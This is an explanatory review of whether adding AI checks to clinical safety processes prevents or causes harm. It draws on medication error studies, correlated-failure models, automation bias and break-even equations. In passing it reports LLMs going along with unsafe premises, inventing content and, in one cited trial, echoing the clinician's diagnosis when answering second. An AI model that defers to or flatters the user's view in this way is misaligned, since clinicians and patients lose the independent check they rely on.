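# Does adding AI to established clinical systems make care safer? Theory, trials and field evidence

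## Existing clinical safeguards and the AI tools added to them

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and write notes. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), AI now influences every stage of diagnosis, from triage to the plan of care. Most of these tools are added to a process in which several people and programs already check one another's work. Researchers have studied the weaknesses of that process for decades. Whether AI makes patients safer depends on how the whole process performs with it.

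### A prescription and its checks

When a hospital doctor enters a drug order in a computer, software checks it against the patient's record and may show a warning. A pharmacist reviews the order and dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient. The doctor, software, pharmacist and nurse are each a layer, meaning any person, rule, device or program in a clinical process that can stop an error before it reaches the patient. Each layer has failure modes, or ways it can go wrong, such as a pharmacist overlooking an interaction between two drugs.

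Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, measured how often hospital staff caught medication errors. They followed patients on 11 units of two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993, when doctors still wrote most orders by hand, and found 334 errors that had injured a patient or could have done so. Doctors made 130 of these errors when ordering, and colleagues caught 63 of them (nurses 55, pharmacists eight). Nurses made 126 errors when giving drugs, and only two of those were caught in time, because no one checks after the nurse. The pharmacists' share is probably too low, because the investigators gathered their reports on the wards and might have missed errors that the pharmacy had already corrected.

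The study is old, but *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals*, a later analysis of incident reports, also found that staff are least likely to catch errors at the administration stage. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, an overview of the literature, reports errors in about 7% of prescriptions and 19% of the occasions when a nurse could make an error in giving a drug.

Software warnings came later. They are a form of decision support, software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or risk scores about a patient. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran unsafe orders for invented patients through a commercial drug database with every alert switched on. (Two of the five authors work for its maker.) The database flagged 94% of the orders. In the 358 hospitals that took the same kind of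 test with the same database between 2017 and 2019, the yearly average was 61% to 69%, and individual hospitals' scores in 2018 ranged from 24% to 100%. The brand of record system explained almost none of this spread. The hospitals differed in how they had set up their alerts. Recent scores average about 75% across hospitals, whichever database they use.

Hospitals have a reason to switch alerts off. Prescribers at one Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Many of the overrides were probably right, because fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had taken the drug before. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening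 reactions, which looks more like habit than judgement.

The pharmacist's review is broader. As *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes it, the pharmacist checks the dose, route, frequency and duration of each order and considers the patient's kidney function, age, weight, allergies and other drugs. In an emergency, the patient may receive the drug without this review. *Nature of dispensing errors in selected hospitals providing free healthcare*, a study of three Sri Lankan hospitals, counted 18 clinically significant drug interactions that pharmacists missed, along with more than 3,400 incomplete prescriptions.

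Many hospitals protect the last step by requiring a second nurse to check the dose. Two people working separately will seldom make the same mistake, but nurses on the wards seldom check separately. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others the first nurse had let the second know what to expect, and these "primed" checks brought no significant reduction in errors, so a hospital can have high compliance and still get very little protection. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, attributes the lack of independent checking to shortages of staff and time, and to familiarity. One nurse said she would not repeat the whole routine for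 an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

### How failure modes become known

Hospitals learned most of this through long use and reports of things that went wrong. Incident reports provide useful examples but unreliable counts. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own systems included harm events that reviewers had found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older Americans. About half were missing, often because staff had not thought of the event as harm, and hospitals had investigated few of the rest. TechTarget, a trade publisher, gives the missing share as 49%, an improvement on the 86% in the inspector general's 2012 report.

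Failure mode and effects analysis, a method from engineering, does not wait for harm. A team writes down every step of a process and every way in which each step can fail. It then scores each failure mode for severity, frequency and detectability, commonly from 1 to 10, where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The product of the scores gives a ranking:

risk priority = severity × frequency × detectability

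The counts by Leape and colleagues show why detectability belongs in the product. Colleagues caught 35 of the 50 wrong doses that doctors ordered, but somebody caught only two of the 34 that nurses gave. A team that looked only at frequency would start with the doctors, although more of the nurses' errors got through (32, against 15 of the doctors'). The scores are judgements, so the product can help set priorities but is not a measured risk. A more serious limit is that the team can score only the failures it thinks of. An unknown failure mode is a way of failing that nobody has described, or whose frequency and triggers nobody has measured.

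AI tools are likely to bring more of these. In older decision support, experts write the rules, and anyone can read a rule and work out where it will fail. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from past cases. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the model becomes less accurate when a patient's data differ from the training data, even if the only difference is the make of scanner. A model can also be accurate on average and still make serious errors. Challen cites a program that classified skin conditions better than clinicians did on test cases but missed more of the malignant ones.

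Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text that read and write free text such as clinical notes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) lists several of their characteristic failures: an LLM may invent content, go along with an unsafe premise, answer differently when the same facts come in another order, or contradict itself when asked the same question again. Clinicians err more when they are tired, and give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently. Despite these different causes, LLMs and clinicians may still err on the same patients, so a hospital has to measure error overlap on its own cases. The measurement also goes out of date, so Amoei and colleagues want a new audit after every material version change, though they concede that this will be hardest where the vendor updates often.

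Incident reports may be less useful for AI tools than for drugs. AHRQ points out that an AI tool can produce output that looks plausible but is clinically wrong, and that existing reporting systems may not pick this up. However, a hospital can test a model, unlike a new nurse, on thousands of old cases or in silent mode (on live cases, with the output hidden from clinicians) before it affects anyone's care. Silent mode does not show how clinicians will behave once they see the output.

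### Harm under the existing process

Ordinary care is not safe, even though its failure modes are well known. The most thorough US estimate of harm from diagnostic error comes from Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*. For 15 dangerous diseases, they multiplied the number of new cases each year by the share that clinicians miss or diagnose late, and by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. They then extrapolated to all diseases and estimated that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 people a year, of whom 371,000 die. Clinicians missed 11% of cases of the dangerous diseases on average, ranging from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses.

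The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000, and a stricter way of counting hospital diagnoses gives 549,000. Earlier estimates ran from 40,000 to 4 million. In *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, an editorial on the study, Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) say the weakest part of the estimate is the share of errors that cause serious harm. That share is based on 374 harms in five studies, two of which were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors are more likely to remember serious ones. They think about half a million is closer to the truth, and would say only that errors contributed to these harms. Their caution seems right, but half a million is still a very large number, and it excludes harm from unnecessary tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled the patient.

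Reviews of individual records disagree too. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) found a diagnostic error in 52 of 347 patients, or 15%, and harm in 43 of those 52, or about one in eight of all patients reviewed. A study of 675 hospital patients that BMJ Group publicised put harmful errors at about one patient in 14 and judged 85% of the errors preventable. OECD's *The economics of diagnostic safety* (2025) estimates that missed, wrong and excess diagnoses together consume 17.5% of health spending. Since the baseline is this uncertain, anyone testing whether an AI tool has improved on it has to measure the old process in the same setting rather than rely on a national figure.

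### Ways of adding AI

"Adding AI" covers several quite different changes, and some of them take a layer away.

| Way of adding AI | Example | Effect on the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the clinician decides | A program suggests diagnoses during a consultation | Adds a layer, but the clinician no longer judges alone |
| A check afterwards | A program reads a finished order and warns of a likely error | Adds a layer behind the clinician |
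| Sorting cases | A program ranks scans by urgency, or picks out those that need only one reader | Changes only the order if every case gets the same reading; removes a layer wherever a case gets fewer readers |
| Writing the record | An LLM drafts the note of a visit | Adds no check, and makes the clinician a proofreader |
| Taking the place of a human layer | A program replaces the second of two radiologists | Removes one layer and adds another |

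The risk from AI record-writing is the easiest to underrate, because a draft note doesn't itself make a diagnosis. But the pharmacist, the alert software and the next doctor all rely on the record. If the clinician who signs the note misses a false entry, several safeguards can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

The table also depends on the assumption that the people in the process will keep working as before, and they may not. AHRQ compares the clinician who becomes a supervisor of automated decisions with the airline pilot of the 1970s and 1980s, when autopilots spread. Pilots missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skill, until research, redesign and training reduced these problems. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output, or on its lack of output, with too little checking, and experiments have shown it in clinicians. It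 leads to errors of omission, in which the clinician misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the clinician acts wrongly by following the tool's output.

How often clinicians have the chance to make these mistakes depends on the tool's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, and that a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each. It flags nine of the ten diseased patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only one alarm in twelve is true. A clinician who trusts the tool too much will overlook the tenth patient and treat some of the 99. One who has learned to dismiss its alarms, as the Alabama prescribers dismissed theirs, gains nothing from it.

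### Comparing two whole processes

A tool's accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether patients are better off. Evaluators have to compare the original process, in which the clinician is unaided (working without the AI tool), with the new one, in which the clinician is aided (working with it) and every other layer operates as it does once the tool is in place. They need to measure the net effect, which is the errors that adding the AI prevents minus the errors it causes, with each error weighted by the harm it does. In 2019, Challen asked for machine-learning experiments to include a comparison of clinicians with and without the tool as standard.

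Adding an AI check to existing care can increase error if clinicians fail to recognise its bad advice or become less vigilant themselves. Evidence from nurses' double-checks suggests that people who share a task do not reliably stay vigilant. Amoei and colleagues write that many deployments of LLMs are based on the assumption that a second automated check "can only reduce error", which leaves out the errors the AI causes. There are still good reasons to expect a benefit. Clinicians can always ignore bad advice, existing care misses many dangerous diseases, and earlier checks have worked. Nurses in Boston stopped 55 bad orders, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites reviews in which electronic ordering with decision support reduced prescribing errors in hospitals, and both prescribing errors and drug injuries in emergency departments.

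The opposite view is that an unproven tool can only add risk to a process whose dangers people have learned to manage. Experience also supports this view, but it leaves out the errors the tool might prevent and the harm that continues without it. Staff have fitted their safeguards to familiar errors, so a tool that fails in unfamiliar ways may get past all of them. Skills may also suffer. Challen cites research on self-driving cars in which people trained alongside automation failed to learn to manage without it. Yet if an AI tool would have caught some of the strokes and infections that clinicians now miss, patients are harmed every year that a hospital waits for proof.

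## Probability models: when a second check lowers the rate of missed errors

The usual argument for adding an AI check begins with a multiplication. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, applies it to laboratory safety. The makers of a benchmark had called current AI models unsafe for laboratories because none got past 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour asks what such a model would add to a person who is also fallible. Suppose a researcher working alone spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%. If a hazard gets through only when both miss it, the share that gets through is

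0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Adding an AI that failed the benchmark but spots 70% of hazards cuts the share of hazards missed from 20% to 6%. A weaker AI that spots 60% cuts it to 8%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who spots only half of the hazards, the AI that spots 70% cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%.

The same arithmetic applies to a radiologist and a program that looks for tumours, and Radpour is right that an AI too inaccurate to work alone can still be a useful second check. But the 6% figure assumes that the errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to miss a hazard the human has missed than any other hazard. It also assumes that the human acts on every correct flag and otherwise works exactly as before. Radpour mentions both conditions, and says the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong output, but his calculation doesn't account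 for either. He also cites clinical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a large improvement but well short of the 70% reduction in his example.

### Errors on the same cases

Let u be the clinician's unaided miss rate and m the AI's miss rate, each averaged over all patients who have the disease. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out what happens to the multiplication in breast screening when some cancers are harder to detect than others. The share that both miss is

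joint miss rate = u × m + covariance

The covariance measures whether the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if the AI tends to miss the same cancers as the clinician, and negative if each tends to catch the cancers that the other tends to miss.

An invented example that keeps Radpour's averages illustrates the size of the covariance. In it, 80% of tumours are easy to see and 20% are hard. The clinician misses 10% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, which averages 20%. The AI misses 20% and 70%, which averages 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 2% of the easy tumours and 42% of the hard ones are missed by both, or 10% of all tumours. The covariance is 0.04, and the AI halves the misses instead of cutting them by 70%, as it would if the misses were independent across all tumours. The two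 averages alone show only that the joint miss rate lies between zero, if the AI catches everything the clinician misses, and 20%, if it catches none of it.

The reason to expect a positive covariance comes from software engineering. In the 1980s engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what would happen if some inputs were harder to handle than others. For each input they defined an intensity, θ, which is the proportion of all the programmers who might have done the job whose version would fail on that input. Two versions written without any contact both fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

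probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Because a variance cannot be negative, the versions fail together at least as often as they would if they failed independently. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under one of two conditions, picked at random. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

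Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the gap depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but with shared difficulty it takes seventeen versions. In another example, adding versions beyond seven makes the vote worse, because more than half of programmers would get some inputs wrong, and on those inputs each added version makes a wrong majority more likely. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the distributions of difficulty for these examples, since hardly any measurements existed.

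*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the experimenters ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst handled 99% of the inputs correctly. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

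The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong after rounding. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and all the faults that Knight and Leveson analysed as shared appeared at both universities. They cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They also said it did not show that multiple versions were useless, only that they might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted.

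A clinician and an AI differ more than two computer science students do, so they may be less likely to fail on the same cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, describe a later model by Littlewood and Miller for versions built with deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so the covariance can be zero or negative. But nobody had a practical way to judge how correlated the failures were without extensively testing the whole system. Littlewood and colleagues thought that even two nuclear reactor protection systems, one sensing temperature and the other pressure, were more likely to have positively correlated failures than independent ones. A radiologist and an AI reading the same image have more in common than those two systems, since a tumour hidden behind dense tissue is hidden from both.

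Breast screening data fit this expectation. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, the tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after an examination that did not detect them. So the AI did much worse on the cancers that the radiologists had not found. Some interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier image, which complicates this comparison. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked again at the images of 46 interval cancers and judged 41% to be truly negative. The AI marked the right place in 35%, so it could have drawn attention to some of those not judged truly negative.

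Error overlap compares the share of cases on which clinician and AI are both wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts needed to calculate this for seven clinical studies, most of which used a simulated AI. In the largest study with a real AI, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of colorectal lesions. They were wrong in 23.1% of their unaided judgements, and the AI was wrong in 27.1%. If these errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 6.3% of judgements, but both were wrong in 13.0%, about twice as many. In a study of spinal fractures, also with a real AI, there was almost no overlap beyond chance, but that study used only 12 X-ray images.

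Two AI systems probably make a worse pair than a clinician and an AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from LLMs' errors than different LLMs' errors differed from one another. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern outside medicine. According to *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), shared difficulty alone would make language models err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and mixing different models does not remove this effect. A hospital that uses one LLM to check another should therefore expect much less protection than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

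How independent an AI's errors are of a clinician's must also depend on why the clinician misses things. An AI does not get tired, so there is no particular reason for its errors to coincide with a clinician's lapses of attention at the end of a night shift. Radpour's multiplication may be about right for such lapses, but it probably underestimates how often both miss faint tumours and unusual presentations.

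### When the AI changes the clinician's decisions

An AI second check is less useful when the AI and the clinician find the same cases difficult. But if a case gets through only when both miss it, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the clinician's own. Adding the AI can raise the miss rate only if it changes what the clinician does.

The simplest change to allow for is that clinicians ignore some of the correct flags. Suppose that errors are independent and that the clinician acts on a share s of the correct flags that concern cases he or she would otherwise miss. The miss rate is then

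u × (1 − s × (1 − m))

With Radpour's figures and s = 1, this is 6%. Campagner and colleagues collected studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision, and these show that s can be far below 1. In a study of knee scans, the radiologists were wrong and the AI right in 284 judgements, and they switched to the right answer in only 46 (16%). Endoscopists switched in 827 of 1,078 such judgements (77%). In Radpour's example, the miss rate would be 17.7% if clinicians switched as often as the radiologists and 9.3% if they switched as often as the endoscopists.

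Clinicians who ignore the AI's flags lose its help but are no worse off than before. Outcomes can get worse when clinicians let the absence of a flag influence them. Strigini and colleagues examined this in computer-aided detection for breast screening, where a program marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Its designers intended the reader to search the whole image, look at the marks, and then examine every marked area as carefully as the ones he or she had noticed unaided. The marks were not supposed to affect how the reader judged anything else. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to this procedure, and thought they might depart from it without noticing. Looking at the image and the marks together is quicker, and readers may not separate noticing an area from judging it.

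They therefore proposed a model with no assumption about how the AI influences the reader. It has two failure rates for the aided clinician. Let a be the clinician's miss rate on cases where the AI is right, and b the miss rate on cases where the AI is wrong. The AI is right in a share 1 − m of cases and wrong in a share m, so

aided miss rate = (1 − m) × a + m × b

The same equation in another form is

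aided miss rate = a + m × (b − a)

The AI lowers the miss rate if this is smaller than u. Subtracting a from both sides and dividing by b − a, which is positive whenever clinicians do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong, gives the break-even point:

m < (u − a) / (b − a)

The numerator is the clinician's ordinary miss rate (u) minus the miss rate when the AI is right (a). The denominator is the miss rate when the AI is wrong (b) minus a. An accurate AI can therefore still do harm if it lowers the miss rate only slightly when it is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong. If a is no lower than u, no improvement in accuracy will make the AI useful. If a is lower than u and b is no higher than u, the AI helps however inaccurate it is.

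If a is as high as u, correct output does no good. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways this could happen. Checking false marks takes time and attention that the reader would otherwise spend on the rest of the image. A true mark surrounded by obviously false ones may also look false.

They also suggest reasons besides laziness why b may be higher than u. Readers learn from experience that an unmarked area seldom contains a cancer, so it is rational to search such areas less. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of women, so a reader who recalls more of them because of the marks may become stricter about unmarked areas. Both habits can be sensible on average and still make a reader miss a cancer they would have found unaided. Wrong output can have a large effect. Amoei and colleagues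 cite a trial in which physicians who received incorrect LLM advice lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy.

The AI's error rate may not be fixed either, because an LLM that sees the clinician's opinion first may agree with it. In 58 sampled cases from another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the LLM repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A value of m measured on the AI alone would be misleading for a tool that sees the clinician's opinion first.

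### A worked example

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with two groups of cancers, easy and difficult. They invented the figures but say the magnitudes are realistic. They give no unaided miss rates, so the two in the table are assumptions added here for comparison.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's miss rate, m | 7% | 41% |
| Clinician's miss rate when the AI is right, a | 14% | 40% |
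| Clinician's miss rate when the AI is wrong, b | 18% | 90% |
| Clinician's unaided miss rate, u (assumed) | 15% | 55% |
| Aided miss rate | 14.3% | 60.5% |
| Break-even value of m | 25% | 30% |

For easy cancers, the AI's miss rate is far below the break-even value, and the clinician does slightly better with the AI than without it. For difficult cancers, the AI's miss rate is above the break-even value. The clinician gains 15 percentage points when the AI is right but loses 35 when it is wrong, and it is wrong often enough that the losses outweigh the gains.

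Whether the AI helps overall depends on the share of cancers that are difficult. If 10% are difficult, clinicians miss 18.9% of all cancers with the AI and 19.0% without it. If 20% are difficult, they miss 23.5% with it and 23.0% without it. The AI starts to increase misses when about 12% of cancers are difficult. In the original example, 20% are difficult in the trial and 10% in ordinary use, so the trial would show the AI increasing misses even though it very slightly reduces them in practice. A trial with too few difficult cases could make a harmful tool look helpful.

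The result at 10% is near zero because two larger changes almost cancel out. Among 10,000 cancers, clinicians with the AI would miss about 65 fewer of the easy ones and 55 more of the difficult ones. Alberdi and colleagues describe this as a transfer of risk from some patients to others, and point out that the patients put at greater risk could belong mostly to one age or ethnic group. They add that a miss may do more harm in some kinds of case than in others. If the difficult cancers in the example were also the more dangerous ones, the AI could reduce misses while increasing harm.

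Suppose the developer can make the AI ten times better, but on only one kind of cancer. Easy cancers are nine times as common, so they seem the obvious choice.

| Version of the AI | AI's own miss rate (10% difficult) | Aided miss rate (10% difficult) | Aided miss rate (20% difficult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 18.9% | 23.5% |
| Ten times better on easy cancers | 4.7% | 18.7% | 23.3% |
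| Ten times better on difficult cancers | 6.7% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Perfect | 0% | 16.6% | 19.2% |

Improving the AI on easy cancers more than halves its own miss rate but barely helps patients. Clinicians miss 14% of these cancers when the AI is right and 18% when it is wrong, so correcting the AI's output lowers their miss rate by at most four percentage points, and only in the 7% of cases where the AI used to fail. On difficult cancers, that difference is 50 points. The AI improved on difficult cancers misses more cancers on its own than the one improved on easy cancers (6.7% against 4.7%), but clinicians miss fewer when they use it. A hospital that compared the two products by the AI's accuracy alone would therefore buy the less effective one.

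The last row of the table shows that clinicians would still miss 16.6% of cancers with a perfect AI, because they overrule or overlook some of its correct marks. The rate can fall further only if clinicians change how they use the output in a way that lowers *a*.

Averages are misleading here for the same reason as in the independence calculation. With 10% difficult cancers, the AI misses 10.4% on average, a averages 16.6%, and the gap between b and a averages 8.6 points. Putting these averages into the equation gives an aided miss rate of 17.5%, a clear improvement on 19.0%, but the true figure is 18.9%. The difference is the covariance between the AI's miss rate and the gap between b and a, since the AI fails most often on the cancers where that gap is largest.

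Strigini and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the model. The calculations for the improved versions hold a and b fixed, but clinicians who notice that a tool has become more reliable may check it less, and then b rises as m falls. The researchers think this would happen slowly in screening, because readers seldom see a cancer that the program has missed. At the original AI's miss rate, a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year, 0.8% of them with cancer, would see about four such cancers a year. The reader would therefore also have few chances to learn where the program is weak.

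### The same quantities in clinical studies

We can apply the equation to real clinicians' decisions using the counts from Campagner and colleagues. The rates below are overall error rates rather than miss rates, because they include false alarms as well as misses.

| | Knee scans (simulated AI) | Colorectal endoscopy (real AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided error rate, u | 23.7% | 23.1% |
| AI's error rate, m | 19.8% | 27.1% |
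| Error rate when the AI was right, a | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Error rate when the AI was wrong, b | 33.7% | 58.2% |
| Break-even value of m | 26.9% | 33.5% |
| Aided error rate | 22.7% | 19.8% |
| Unaided clinician and AI both wrong | 5.4% | 13.0% |

Both AIs were below the break-even value and both helped. The radiologists' AI was more accurate than both the radiologists and the endoscopists' AI, and they gained one percentage point from it. The endoscopists gained more than three points from an AI that was less accurate than they were. The bottom row shows what a team would achieve if it picked the right answer whenever either the clinician or the AI had it. The radiologists could have cut their error rate to 5.4%, but it stayed at 22.7%, mostly because they kept to their own wrong answers.

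In the colorectal study, endoscopists changed 1,072 judgements from wrong to right after seeing the AI's answer, and 713 from right to wrong. The change in overall accuracy reflects only the difference, a net gain of 359 correct judgements, so it doesn't show how many errors the AI caused. It also doesn't weight errors by the harm they could do.

Most of the 58.2% value for b reflects shared difficulty rather than automation bias. Where the AI was wrong, the endoscopists had already been wrong in 47.9% of judgements before they saw its answer, and seeing it raised their error rate by about ten points. Where the AI was right, seeing its answer lowered their error rate from 14.0% to 5.5%. Strigini and colleagues had warned that a large gap between b and a may mean that the clinician follows the AI, or only that both find the same cases hard. To distinguish between these explanations, an evaluator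 needs the clinician's unaided answer on the same case. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals collect such answers in an audit before they adopt a tool.

In all seven studies, clinicians were more accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before, but they were more accurate than the AI itself in only three. This is encouraging, though the design favours the AI in one respect, because clinicians searched each case and committed to an answer before the AI could influence them. The studies therefore cannot show the reduced searching that Alberdi and colleagues describe. In ordinary use, the AI's output is often on the screen from the start.

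### What an unknown failure mode leaves out

To use the model, an evaluator has to divide cases into groups and estimate each group's frequency and four rates within it. If the AI has an unknown failure mode, the evaluator does not know how common the affected group is, the AI's miss rate m within it, or the clinician's miss rate b when the AI fails that way. The overall estimate of m can still be accurate, because a rare group hardly affects it.

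A rare type of cancer can still determine whether the AI reduces missed cancers overall. Suppose that the example with 10% difficult cancers also includes a type that nobody has described. Unaided clinicians miss 30% of these cancers, and the AI misses 90%. When the AI leaves one unmarked, clinicians miss it 90% of the time, so the aided miss rate is about 85%. In the original example, the AI prevented ten misses per 10,000 cancers. Eighteen cancers of the undescribed type in every 10,000 would cancel that benefit, and a test set of 1,000 cancers would contain about two of them.

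Testing can show that such failures are rare, but it takes many cases. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that a tester who wants 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one case in 1,000 needs about 4,600 cases in a row without a failure. When the failure is a missed cancer, those cases must all be patients who have cancer, so if one person in 100 has the disease, the tester needs about 460,000 people. A cautious tester treats the program as new after any change and starts counting again.

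Evaluators can estimate m from old scans or in silent mode, but they can measure b only on cases where clinicians saw wrong output. If an AI misses 7% of cancers, a study of 1,000 cancers contains only 70 such cases, spread across all the ways the AI can fail. For most AI tools, b is therefore likely to be the least certain number in the calculation, and there is no estimate of it for an unknown failure mode.

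### False alarms

The calculations so far cover patients who have the disease, but Strigini and colleagues note that the same equations apply to healthy patients. For healthy patients, m is the share whom the AI wrongly flags, u is the clinician's unaided false-alarm rate, and a and b are the clinician's false-alarm rates when the AI is right and when it is wrong. A tool that passes the break-even test for missed disease can still fail it for false alarms.

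This is likely under the rule behind Radpour's multiplication, in which a flag from either the clinician or the AI is enough. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The clinician catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, while the AI catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%. Assume that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Diseased patients found (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
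|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 8.0 | 50 |
| Either one flags | 9.4 | 144 |
| Both must flag | 5.6 | 5 |

The either-one rule finds 1.4 more patients and causes 94 more false alarms. Requiring both to flag a case nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the cases of disease. Campagner and colleagues show that requiring agreement can be more accurate when the disease is rare, while accepting either flag can be more accurate when it is common. Overlapping errors increase the number of cancers that both parties miss, but they reduce the total number of false alarms under the either-one rule because more of those alarms fall on the same healthy patients.

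Radpour gives false alarms little weight, writing that "a false positive is an operational friction", while a missed hazard can be a catastrophe. That may be true in a laboratory, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but in medicine it can lead to a biopsy or an unnecessary treatment. False alarms also affect the miss rate, because a and b depend on how closely clinicians still attend to the flags. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode nearly all the flags.

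To combine the two calculations, an evaluator has to weigh the harms. If p is the share of patients with the disease, the net effect per patient is

p × (fall in miss rate) × (harm of a miss) − (1 − p) × (rise in false-alarm rate) × (harm of a false alarm)

When one patient in 100 has the disease, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point helps one patient in 10,000, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point affects 99 in 10,000. An AI that does both does more good than harm only if a missed case is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. That may well be true if the disease is an aggressive cancer and a false alarm leads only to a repeat scan, but it is much less likely if the disease is a slow-growing tumour and a false alarm leads to an operation.

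## Accident theory: how errors pass from one layer to the next

The equations for a second check take the error rates of the clinician and the AI as given. They leave out how an error in one layer becomes information for the next, and how a new layer changes the work of the people around it. Accident researchers have studied both questions in power stations, aircraft and hospitals for decades.

### The Swiss cheese model

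In the field's best-known model, the British psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another (*Human error*, 2000). Alarms, surgeons, pharmacists and written procedures are all slices, and all have holes. A hole in one slice seldom matters, because the next slice is usually solid at that point. Patients are harmed when holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes are active failures, the slips and mistakes of people in direct contact with the patient. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, which result from decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years.

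*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a review of the Swiss cheese model and its critics, describes a survey of health professionals who used the model regularly. Most thought that closing a hole would make a system safer, but few chose adding a barrier. This is surprising because the model seems to imply that adding a barrier would help, since another slice can only block more errors.

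Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that the model assumes independent barriers. In a hospital, a new barrier can weaken the others, because a nurse who knows that software has checked the dose may look at it less carefully. Reason's famous drawing doesn't show this effect, but his text leaves more room for it, since he wrote that the holes continually open, shut and move. In a 1993 version of the model, he also drew a separate path, absent from the famous drawing, by which managers' decisions weaken the barriers directly.

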